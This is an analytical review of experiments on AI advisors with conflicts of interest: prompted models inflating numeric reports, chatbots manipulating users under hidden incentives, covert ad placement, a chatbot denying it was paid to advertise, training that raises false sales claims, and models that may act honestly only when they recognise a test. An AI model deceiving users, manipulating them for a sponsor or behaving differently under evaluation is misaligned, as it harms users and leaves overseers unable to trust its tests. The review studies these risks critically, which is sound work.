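The experiment also never paired a warned player with a helpful advisor. The combined scores for warned players appear to reuse the helpful-advisor games played without a warning. Gemini could therefore have improved because it told good plans from bad ones, or because it ignored all advice once warned. A warning that made it ignore all advice would also remove the benefit of helpful advice, which had raised its success rate from 78% to 96%.

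These advisors also differed from a salesperson because their goal was for the player to fail. A seller and a buyer usually share some interests, so the buyer needs to adjust for the seller's bias instead of simply rejecting the advice.

### A number game for receivers

No published experiment seems to pair a language-model receiver with a Crawford–Sobel sender whose numeric bias is stated. *Information Bargaining* (2025) has model receivers, but it studies Bayesian persuasion, where the sender commits to a rule in advance. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) finds that models' choices in games depend on the numbers other models send them, but cautions that this doesn't show that the models share a code for what the numbers mean.

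The missing experiment would be easy to run on Hasani Balyani and colleagues' released messages. An experimenter could show a model one of these messages, state the bias, ask for an action and calculate *d*. Stating the bias may reduce the task to subtraction, so in a second version the experimenter could show the model 20 earlier messages from the same sender, along with the true values, and let it work out the bias. In a third, the experimenter could tell the model only that the sender earns a commission.

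Each version should include some honest senders. A model that turns a report of "0.62" into 0.50 for a biased sender and leaves it at 0.62 for an honest one is discounting correctly. If it subtracts 0.12 from both, it is discounting every report regardless of the sender's motive, and it will lose as much on the honest sender as a receiver that takes reports at face value loses on the biased one.

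## People advised by a conflicted model

People who don't know that a model has a hidden goal tend to move partway towards whatever it promotes, and most don't notice the promotion. Warnings about the model's motives reduced persuasion in political conversations but made little difference when people were choosing books. None of these studies uses the number game, so nobody has measured how much a person would subtract from a number, such as 0.52, that a model reports.

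### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 exchanges. Before and after the conversation, each person rated a related statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model could have one of five kinds of hidden incentive:

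| Hidden incentive | Example of a question | Statement that people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency and engagement | What can I do about feeling lonely? | AI can provide emotional support |
| Productivity over well-being | Should I put my career before my quality of life? | Overworking can improve life outcomes |
| Data collection | Can I trust companies with my data? | Companies generally act in users' interests |
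| Commercial influence | Should I start investing? | Investing more is generally beneficial, even at high risk |
| Influence over information | Should schools allow AI in class? | AI tools can help people learn |

Each incentive had a harmful and a prosocial version. With a lonely user, for example, the harmful version had the model encourage dependence on the chatbot, while the prosocial version had it offer support that respected the user's independence. In one group for each version, the model received a profile of the user, including their job, values, personality and initial rating, and had to tailor its arguments to that profile. In another group, the model gave generic advice. Two neutral groups, one with profiles and one without, brought the total to six conditions.

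The model had instructions to keep its incentive secret and steer the user towards the option that the incentive favoured. At every turn, the instructions also listed three manipulative tactics, such as inducing guilt or citing an authority, and the model could use one or none. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a model instructed to manipulate them, but not how often a model would manipulate people without such instructions.

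People's ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, counting increases and decreases alike, so opposite changes don't cancel out. This figure pools all six conditions, including the neutral ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The net movement towards the statements, calculated from the published effect size, was about 3 points. That probably understates the steering, because the harmful and prosocial versions pushed people in different directions.

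The clearest sign that the hidden incentive mattered is that the odds of a person's rating moving in the harmful direction were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive. That could mean, for example, a rise from 40% of people to 57%. Shen and colleagues don't report whether personalization made the model more persuasive, although people who read a sample of the conversations rated the tailored ones as more personal.

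They also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o doing best. Adding the user's profile noticeably improved only one model's predictions.

These predictions are less useful than the correlations suggest. GPT-4o missed the final rating by 14.3 points on average, and the other three by 15.6 to 16.6. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have missed by 15.7. (On squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, all four models did slightly better than that forecaster.)

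Methods for detecting manipulation in text did even worse. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods, and only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how much people changed their minds (correlation 0.14). A model judge that flags manipulative wording therefore predicts poorly how much that wording will change people's minds.

### Whether people notice

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalized product placements into its answers. It inferred a user's interests from the conversation, picked one of ten products related to the topic at random, and mentioned it where it seemed relevant. The 179 participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, used it for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a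 small "Sponsored" link below the answer.

Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. Several assumed the chatbot mentioned a brand because the brand was popular. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers look better supported.

This may be why people who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who used it without ads. Ads didn't improve ratings of the weaker GPT-3.5 in the same way. Each group had only about 30 people, so a difference between two groups would have to be about half a standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance.

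After this work was published in a journal, Tang and Shin (2026) summarized it in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, writing that the ads "influenced people's choices about products". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it recorded what people said about the chatbot's influence, not what they bought. Only seven people clicked on any link in the answers.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* comes closer to a real purchase. Its 2,012 participants, all regular readers of eBooks, each chose a book from a large catalogue and expected to receive it. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while the rest talked to one of five recent models. The last column shows how accurately people identified promoted books. It gives the average share of the books each person named that were actually promoted,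 counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
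| Chatbot with orders to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books in a chat made little difference by itself. Telling the model to persuade produced the large increase, which didn't differ significantly between the five models. When the model also had to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but fewer noticed that it was trying to persuade them.

The models rarely made things up to promote sponsored books. Outright false claims were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Instead, the models praised the sponsored books and added caveats to the others or described them perfunctorily. Conversations in which a model made the alternatives sound less appealing were the most likely to end with the customer choosing a sponsored book. But the experimenters didn't control which tactics the models used, so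 a customer's hesitancy may have prompted both the caveats and the choice.

It is hard to say how much this harmed anyone. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average, and people could still have picked one they liked. When offered $1 instead of their book, between 30% and 39% of people in each of the five groups kept the book. After learning about the sponsorship, about another 5% of people in the persuasion groups switched to the money. Customers would lose more by choosing a pricier flight or an unsuitable investment.

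### Labels and warnings

Since models told to favour a sponsor often don't disclose it, the company that runs the chatbot usually has to label the sponsored content. In Tang and colleagues' study, about half the people shown labelled ads didn't notice the label, and only four clicked on it for an explanation. About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads instead. One complained that it had first denied being paid to advertise, a lie about its motive that would mislead any user who tried to check by asking.

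Labelling the ads lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but people who saw labelled ads from GPT-4o still rated its answers as more helpful and credible than people who saw no ads did.

In the book experiment, people received a warning before they started and saw a label on every promoted book. The share choosing a sponsored book was only 5.7 percentage points lower than without these measures. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 12 or 13 points. The two groups also took part in separate studies about two weeks apart, so other differences between them could have affected the comparison.

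A warning worked better in politics. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A model tried to change each person's view on housing or one of 15 other political questions, usually by arguing against their initial view. Some people first read a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue.

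In this preprint's pooled results from both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% range 37% to 60%). Without a warning, views moved by about 8 points out of 100. But the pooled reduction in points was only 2.1, about a quarter of 8, presumably because the two calculations weight the topics differently. The 48% estimate is therefore less certain than its range implies.

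The warning may also have had a larger effect than the percentage shows. People who give an extreme answer the first time often give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Because the model usually argued against the first answer, this drift looks like persuasion, and a warning can't prevent it.

The second experiment also tested a more specific warning, which said that this model had instructions to persuade the reader and in which direction. In the opening case, the buyer would learn from such a warning that the bias is positive, but not that it is 0.12. Compared with no warning, the general warning reduced the change in views by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5.

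The difference between the two warnings is far too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.86), but the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference. Its margin of error was about 3 points either way, so naming the direction might have nearly doubled the benefit of the general warning. Naming the direction may also have added little because people can tell within a few messages which side a model is arguing. Shoppers often can't tell which product an advisor earns most from, so naming the direction could matter more for them.

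Neither experiment included a model that gave balanced information, so we don't know whether warned people became better at recognizing slanted arguments or just less willing to listen. The warnings didn't measurably reduce people's general trust in AI, but that doesn't show how warned people would treat good advice. Orchinik and Rand say this still needs testing.

### From advice to action

Two experiments with advisors that had no conflicting payoff help to show how much of what a model recommends reaches people's decisions.

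In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean workers to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. Their bonus depended on how the chosen portfolio performed in a simulation. After making a first choice, each worker saw one of two AI-written recommendations and could revise. The aggressive recommendation put 30% into a very risky product, and the cautious one put in 5%.

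About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into the final portfolios, with a 95% range from 30% to 43%. Eighty-one percent of the workers revised their choice. Nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation they had seen, by about half the suggested amount. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

If people responded in the same way to a conflicted advisor whose motive they didn't know, they would take on about 37% of its bias. To move the average client by 0.12, the advisor would have to shift its recommendation by 0.12/0.37, or about 0.32. The calculation is the same for an audience in which 37% of people are credulous and the rest correct fully for the bias.

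But these workers gave only partial weight even to unbiased advice, so partial adjustment doesn't by itself show that people are correcting for a motive. Some were also overconfident. About 27% believed their first portfolio beat the recommendation on both risk and return, although this was true for only 3%.

Advice had no detectable effect on behaviour in Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, but they are also consistent with the model having reduced donations by as much as £10.

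People rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisors, so distrust doesn't explain the lack of an effect. A more likely reason is that the model put little pressure on people. It had no goal beyond staying on topic, it suggested an amount in only 64% of conversations, and in 87% it affirmed what the person already intended. When the experimenters asked the same model directly how to split the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues also told everyone truthfully that the study involved no deception. The result is weak evidence about how people respond to a model that is trying to get a particular answer and keeps pressing for it.

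### Credulous or calibrated?

The book experiment allows the best comparison. Sponsorship was random, so a model's enthusiasm for a sponsored book was no evidence that the book suited the reader, and a calibrated shopper would have ignored it. People chose a sponsored book 27% of the time when the chatbot described all books neutrally, and the rate would have been 100% if everyone had followed the sales talk. The actual rate with sales talk was 61%, a little under halfway between the two. Among people who saw the warning and labels, it was 55.5%, about 39% of the way from 27% to 100%.

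On average, people take the model's advice partly at face value and don't correct for its bias as a calibrated receiver would. This average could come from two groups, one that follows the model and one that ignores it, or from many people who each give the advice some weight.

Trusting a model without knowing its motive can be reasonable. If most chatbots have no sponsor, someone who mostly believes them will usually be right. The people who received a warning are a fairer test of whether users correct enough for a conflict of interest, and in the book experiment they still corrected too little. Human receivers in the laboratory sender–receiver games also corrected too little, even though they knew the exact bias.

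We can be fairly certain that people who don't know the advisor's motive fail to correct fully for it, since many chose promoted books and few noticed the promotion. We can be much less certain that they would stay this credulous with experience, because each person had a single session and never saw how good the advice had been. An experimenter could test this by letting people use the same conflicted advisor for 30 rounds, revealing the true value after each one, and checking whether they start to discount the advice.

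## What prompted payoffs say about more capable advisors

Experiments with prompted payoffs are good evidence about what current models do when an operator's prompt asks them to serve the operator. They are weak evidence about a more capable advisor with an aim of its own. For the number game, that inference would go like this:

1. A model whose prompt gave it a payoff for moving the receiver to the state plus *b* reported the state plus *b*.
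2. It did this because it was pursuing the payoff, not just carrying out an instruction.
3. An advisor that acquired such an aim in training would pursue it in the same way.
4. The advisor would behave in real use as it does in tests.
5. Greater skill would not change its behaviour.

Only step 1 is an experimental result. Even if the other four steps were independent and each 80% likely, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

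### Motive or instruction?

A salesperson motivated by commission tries harder when the commission is larger, and she still wants it after a customer asks for neutral advice. If prompted payoffs gave models this kind of motive, we would expect the size of the payoff to affect their advice.

Offers of money don't seem to make models more accurate. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each of five prompts:

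| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention pay | 68.5% |
| Says there is no pay | 68.1% |
| Offers $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Says the model is a human participant, without pay | 68.6% |
| Says the model is a human participant, with $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Each average covers 3,680 answers, so the bonus is unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about 3 percentage points. (Some of the printed *p*-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages make the point without them.)

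Belotti and colleagues' explanation is that a model cannot hold back effort, because every prompt sets off a fixed computation. That is too strong for reasoning models, which can vary how much reasoning they write before they answer. A simpler explanation is that all five prompts told the model to be as accurate as possible, so the money only added a reason to do what it was already doing. An advisor's payoff conflicts with accuracy. A closer test would be to offer the model $0.50 for each wrong answer, without telling it to earn the money, and check whether accuracy fell.

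Still, the experiments on advice suggest much the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight about as often at a 20% commission as at 1%. In the number game, models added their bias almost every time even at *b* = 0.01, where the most they could gain from a credulous receiver was 0.0001. If they had been weighing that gain against even a slight fixed reluctance to write something false, they should have stayed honest.

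Prompted goals are also easy to override. In *Just Ask for a Table*, customers did this with short requests. A salesperson may honour such a request, but she still wants the commission.

However, models don't follow the wording blindly. In Taylor and Bergen's game, GPT-4 Turbo almost stopped misreporting its choice when a lie couldn't earn it any points, so its reports evidently depended on whether a lie would serve the goal in its instructions. A prompted payoff therefore seems to work like an assignment, which the model carries out with some intelligence but readily gives up. These experiments can't show how a model would pursue an aim it was less ready to give up.

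### Conflicts that nobody prompted

Some conflicts of interest arise without a prompt. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for purposes such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. Models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the products' benchmark results justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. A shift of 0.2 positions is equivalent to moving a product up one place in one ranking out of five.

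The user wants the best product and the model's maker wants customers, so their interests conflict. But a model may favour its maker's products without having a motive to do so. Its training data may have included more of the maker's own product descriptions, or the products may have strengths that the benchmarks miss. An experimenter could test whether the model's beliefs about its maker matter by telling it that a different company had made it. If the model then favoured that company's products, those beliefs would be the cause. If it still favoured its real maker's products, the cause would more likely be its training text.

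A model's advice may be slanted without obviously benefiting anyone. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models rank artificial intelligence above other plausible options in their recommendations, and whether they estimate higher salaries for AI jobs than for otherwise matched jobs. Such a bias could affect a student's choice of career even if no operator had asked for it.

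Unprompted slants also complicate the usual control, because a model may be biased even without a prompted payoff. Subtracting the control's results isolates the effect of the prompt but hides any slant the model already had.

### Algorithms trained on the Crawford–Sobel game

Training can give a sender a payoff without any instruction. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained a sender and a receiver together on the Crawford–Sobel game. Both were simple learning algorithms, not language models. Each kept a table of how well its choices had done, increasingly picked the ones that had done best, and experimented less over time.

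In the main version, the state takes one of six equally likely values, spaced 0.2 apart from 0 to 1. The sender has six messages, which mean nothing at the start. A partition equilibrium therefore sorts the six states into groups, with one message for each group. For the sender not to prefer the message of the group above, each group must contain at least 20*b* − 2 more states than the group below it. The most informative equilibria follow from that condition:

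| Bias *b* | States in each group, from lowest to highest | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 2, 4 | 0.36 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1, 5 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.30 | 6 | 0 |

Over 1,000 simulations at each bias, the algorithms nearly always learned a partition, and they revealed less as the bias grew. Between 0.10 and 0.30, they reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. At lower biases, they fell further short of the most informative equilibrium. They revealed everything only when the bias was close to zero, and by about 0.05 they settled on groups of one, two and three states.

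The trained algorithms revealed no more than the most informative equilibrium of their game, as cheap-talk theory predicts, while the prompted language models revealed far more than the most informative equilibrium of theirs. This counts against step 3, but the two kinds of sender differ in more than the source of their payoff. "0.52" already has a meaning for a language model, so the model can inflate a number. Condorelli and Furlan's sender has no numbers to inflate, because its messages mean only what the receiver has learned to infer from them.

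The outcome also depends on the receiver. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, a similar algorithm plays the sender, but the receiver knows the sender's current strategy and responds to it perfectly. Partition equilibria then become unstable, and a biased sender keeps changing its strategy.

In simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender came to use the same message for all the highest states. The messages for lower states kept changing meaning. In one state, the sender learned to use the message for a higher state, then switched to another message in that higher state, and eventually the message for the lowest state fell out of use. The sender then began using that message for middling states, and the cycle continued. Because the receiver kept up with every change, the messages stayed highly informative, and both sides did better than in the most informative equilibrium.

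The simulations gave similar results when each message had a natural meaning and either some receivers took it at face value or the sender's payoff fell slightly for departing from it. So the lack of a shared language probably doesn't fully explain why Condorelli and Furlan's senders became vague. Their receiver also had to learn by trial and error, alongside the sender.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* conjectures that if the receiver learned more slowly than the sender, the messages would become more extreme and might eventually convey nothing. This seems the most relevant case for a chatbot, since a company can learn from all its users' conversations while each user sees only their own. An experimenter could test this conjecture by training a language model on the number game with fast-learning and slow-learning receivers, and could then compare its messages with those of the same model under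 a prompted payoff.

### Language models trained to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a competitive payoff, though not a numeric one. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people, who each compared two versions and chose one.

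One training method had the model imitate the winning versions. The other also had it predict what the simulated people thought of both. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked the models' output for 1,024 new items in each task, and found false or misleading claims in these percentages of it:

| Model and training | Sales pitches | Campaign statements | Social media posts |
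|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.9 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen, imitation | 1.4 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen, imitation and prediction | 1.3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama, before training | 2.3 | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama, imitation | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama, imitation and prediction | 2.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Most rates rose, but they started low. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media reported in the abstract is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 29%.

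Two of the abstract's three headline comparisons also combine results from different training runs. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% comes from training Llama by imitation alone, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from the other training method, which increased sales by 5.9%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

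The sales results are the most relevant to commercial advice, but they are also the weakest. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is three or four extra pitches out of 1,024 and could easily be chance. Qwen's rose more, but after imitation training it won only 50.1% of contests against its untrained version, so false claims and sales didn't rise together. Qwen's increase on social media, by contrast, is too large to attribute to chance.

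Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason.

Some of the false claims were inventions, like the laboratory ranking in the opening case. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Others were much smaller, such as a post that counted as disinformation because it gave a death toll of 80 where the article reported at least 78.

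It isn't clear that training gave these models an aim. Both methods teach a model to imitate pitches that won, and those pitches may contain more specific details, some of them wrong. An experimenter could test this by telling a trained model that buyers will check every claim and reject any pitch with an error. A model that had the aim of making sales should become more accurate, while one that had only picked up a style would probably keep inventing details. Training can also make advice more accurate, as it did for the house sellers that Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded for their buyers' true beliefs, so the effect depends heavily on what the developer rewards.

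### If the model recognizes the test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Hasani Balyani and colleagues didn't measure this. Their game should be easy to recognize as a test, since real customers don't supply a payoff formula and a fact to six decimal places.

Two of Belotti and colleagues' prompts told the model that it was taking part in an academic experiment, and its accuracy hardly changed. This is limited evidence about how advisors behave when they know they are being tested, because the other prompts also looked like tests. A model that tries to be accurate everywhere also has no reason to change its behaviour when it notices a test, whereas an advisor that misleads people might.

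The resulting error could go either way. Suppose a model recognizes a share *q* of test conversations, deceives at rate *h* in those and at rate *r* in the rest. The experimenter measures

*qh* + (1 − *q*)*r*

but wants to know *r*, the rate when the model doesn't think it is in a test. If the model recognizes half the conversations and is always honest in them, a measured rate of 10% means that *r* is 20%. If it instead takes the test for a game in which players are supposed to bluff, it might deceive in 18% of the conversations it recognizes and only 2% of the others. The measured rate would again be 10%.

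Tests will tend to understate deception in real use if they look like checks on honesty, and overstate it if they look like games. The number game looks more like a game theory exercise, and a model may write "0.52" there because no real buyer seems to be involved.

More capable models will probably be better at recognizing tests, which could make them seem more honest than earlier models when they aren't. Suppose each new model deceives 20% of the time in real use but never when it recognizes a test. If recognition rises from 20% to 80% of test conversations, the measured rate of deception falls from 16% to 4%, while the rate in real use stays at 20%. Experimenters could check for this by varying how realistic the setting is while keeping the payoffs fixed. They could also search the model's reasoning for mentions of a test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

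### What greater skill changes

In the theory, the maximum number of intervals a sender can reveal depends only on its bias. At *b* = 0.12, the maximum is two, however capable the sender is. On this account, a more capable advisor with the same bias therefore has no reason to be vaguer.

But the formula assumes the sender knows the state exactly. Suppose a less knowledgeable advisor can only estimate what a product is worth, and its best estimates are spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. That range is half as wide as the full scale, so a bias of 0.12 has the same effect as a bias of 0.24 on the full scale. The lower interval then covers only estimates from 0.25 to 0.26, and the buyer learns almost nothing.

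If the advisor knows the exact value, the cut-off stays at 0.26 but the estimates below it now extend down to 0, and the buyer's average loss falls from about 0.082 to 0.035. Here, a biased advisor is more useful when it knows more, though its motives are the same.

Skill at modelling the receiver is less welcome, because an advisor could use it to mislead only the people likely to believe it. If one buyer in ten is credulous and the advisor can tell which one, it could write "0.52" to that buyer and the honest figure, "0.40", to everybody else. Its average inflation would be only 0.012, and subtracting that from its reports would barely correct the figure the credulous buyer received. A test that used only an experienced receiver might find no inflation.

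A more capable advisor may also be better at misleading people without saying anything false, by choosing the true facts about a product that are most likely to persuade a particular buyer. No experiment on conflicted advice seems to have measured how this ability grows with capability, but research on persuasion gives an idea of how much it could matter.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had strong incentives to win. Both tried to persuade members of the public about British policy in text chats. The next table shows how much more these chats raised agreement with the persuader's position, on a 100-point scale, than a chat about an unrelated subject did.

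| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Lead of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against AI limited to human length and speed | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more when they were more persuasive. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

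The AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to similar limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from supplying more information quickly, but the limits changed both length and speed, so it's unclear which mattered. Coached debaters also made 54% more checkable claims than before without becoming detectably more persuasive.

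These models had instructions to persuade, so their goal was also prompted. The comparison is between AI and people, so we can't use it to predict how much more persuasive the next model will be. It does suggest that a model with a slanted aim could move people further than a human salesperson with the same aim, at least by text. In the pension experiment, people moved only partway towards the recommendation. A more persuasive advisor with the same bias might have moved them further and so done more harm.

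It also suggests that a persuasive advisor would be wordy and full of facts, not vague. But policy debates reward argument, and a sender might still choose vagueness where it earned a higher payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show what models would do in such a setting, and say the next experiment they would run is a game that rewards vagueness.

### Why prompted experiments are still worth running

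The best defence of prompted payoffs is that operators use prompts too. A shop that wants its assistant to favour the house brand will usually say so in the system prompt, because that is much cheaper than training a model. In these cases, the experiment steers the model the same way the operator would. A customer who pays $750 too much for a flight loses the same amount whether the model had a goal of earning the commission or only followed an instruction.

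Prompts can also strongly affect people's real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people were much more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model was told to persuade them. That result is evidence about current commercial risks, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about what models want.

Generalizing from these experiments assumes that their prompts resemble the ones companies use. Real system prompts are probably longer and may include rules about honesty, and companies may have revised them many times to find the wording that sells best. Experimenters could reduce this uncertainty by testing prompts from real products.

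Prompted experiments also show whether existing safety training stops models from misreporting to users. In the number game, models reported the state plus their bias even when the prompt asked for honesty, so their training evidently doesn't prevent such reports. That training might not do much to stop an advisor that had acquired a similar aim in some other way, either. This is a reason for concern about more capable advisors, but it doesn't predict how they will behave, because developers may train them differently.

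| Inference | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator's prompt can make a current model's advice worse for the user | Supported | Sponsorship instructions changed recommendations in the flight-booking tests, and orders to persuade changed people's choice of books |
| Current models with a stated numeric bias inflate their reports instead of becoming vague | Supported for biases up to 0.12 | Eight models did so, although nearly all the evidence comes from one preprint |
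| A larger promised reward makes a model pursue it harder | Unsupported | Bonuses didn't change accuracy, and larger commissions made little difference to recommendations |
| A model that favours its maker's products wants its maker to profit | Unsupported | Training text or gaps in the benchmarks could explain the small shift that Dubash and Friedler found |
| Training a model to win customers makes it less truthful | Weak | Most rates of false claims rose in El and Zou's experiment, but the changes in sales pitches could be chance |
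| An advisor with a trained aim would inflate numbers as prompted models do | Unsupported | Trained algorithms became vague or kept changing their language, depending on the receiver, and nobody has trained a language model on this game |
| A model that is honest in tests will be honest in use | Weak | It may recognize the test, and more capable models will probably do so more often |
| A more capable advisor with the same bias would be vaguer | Unsupported | The theoretical limit doesn't fall with skill, and greater knowledge can make messages more informative |
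| A more capable advisor with the same bias would mislead people further | Weak | AI already persuades better than expert humans by text, but that research didn't test conflicted advice or compare levels of capability |
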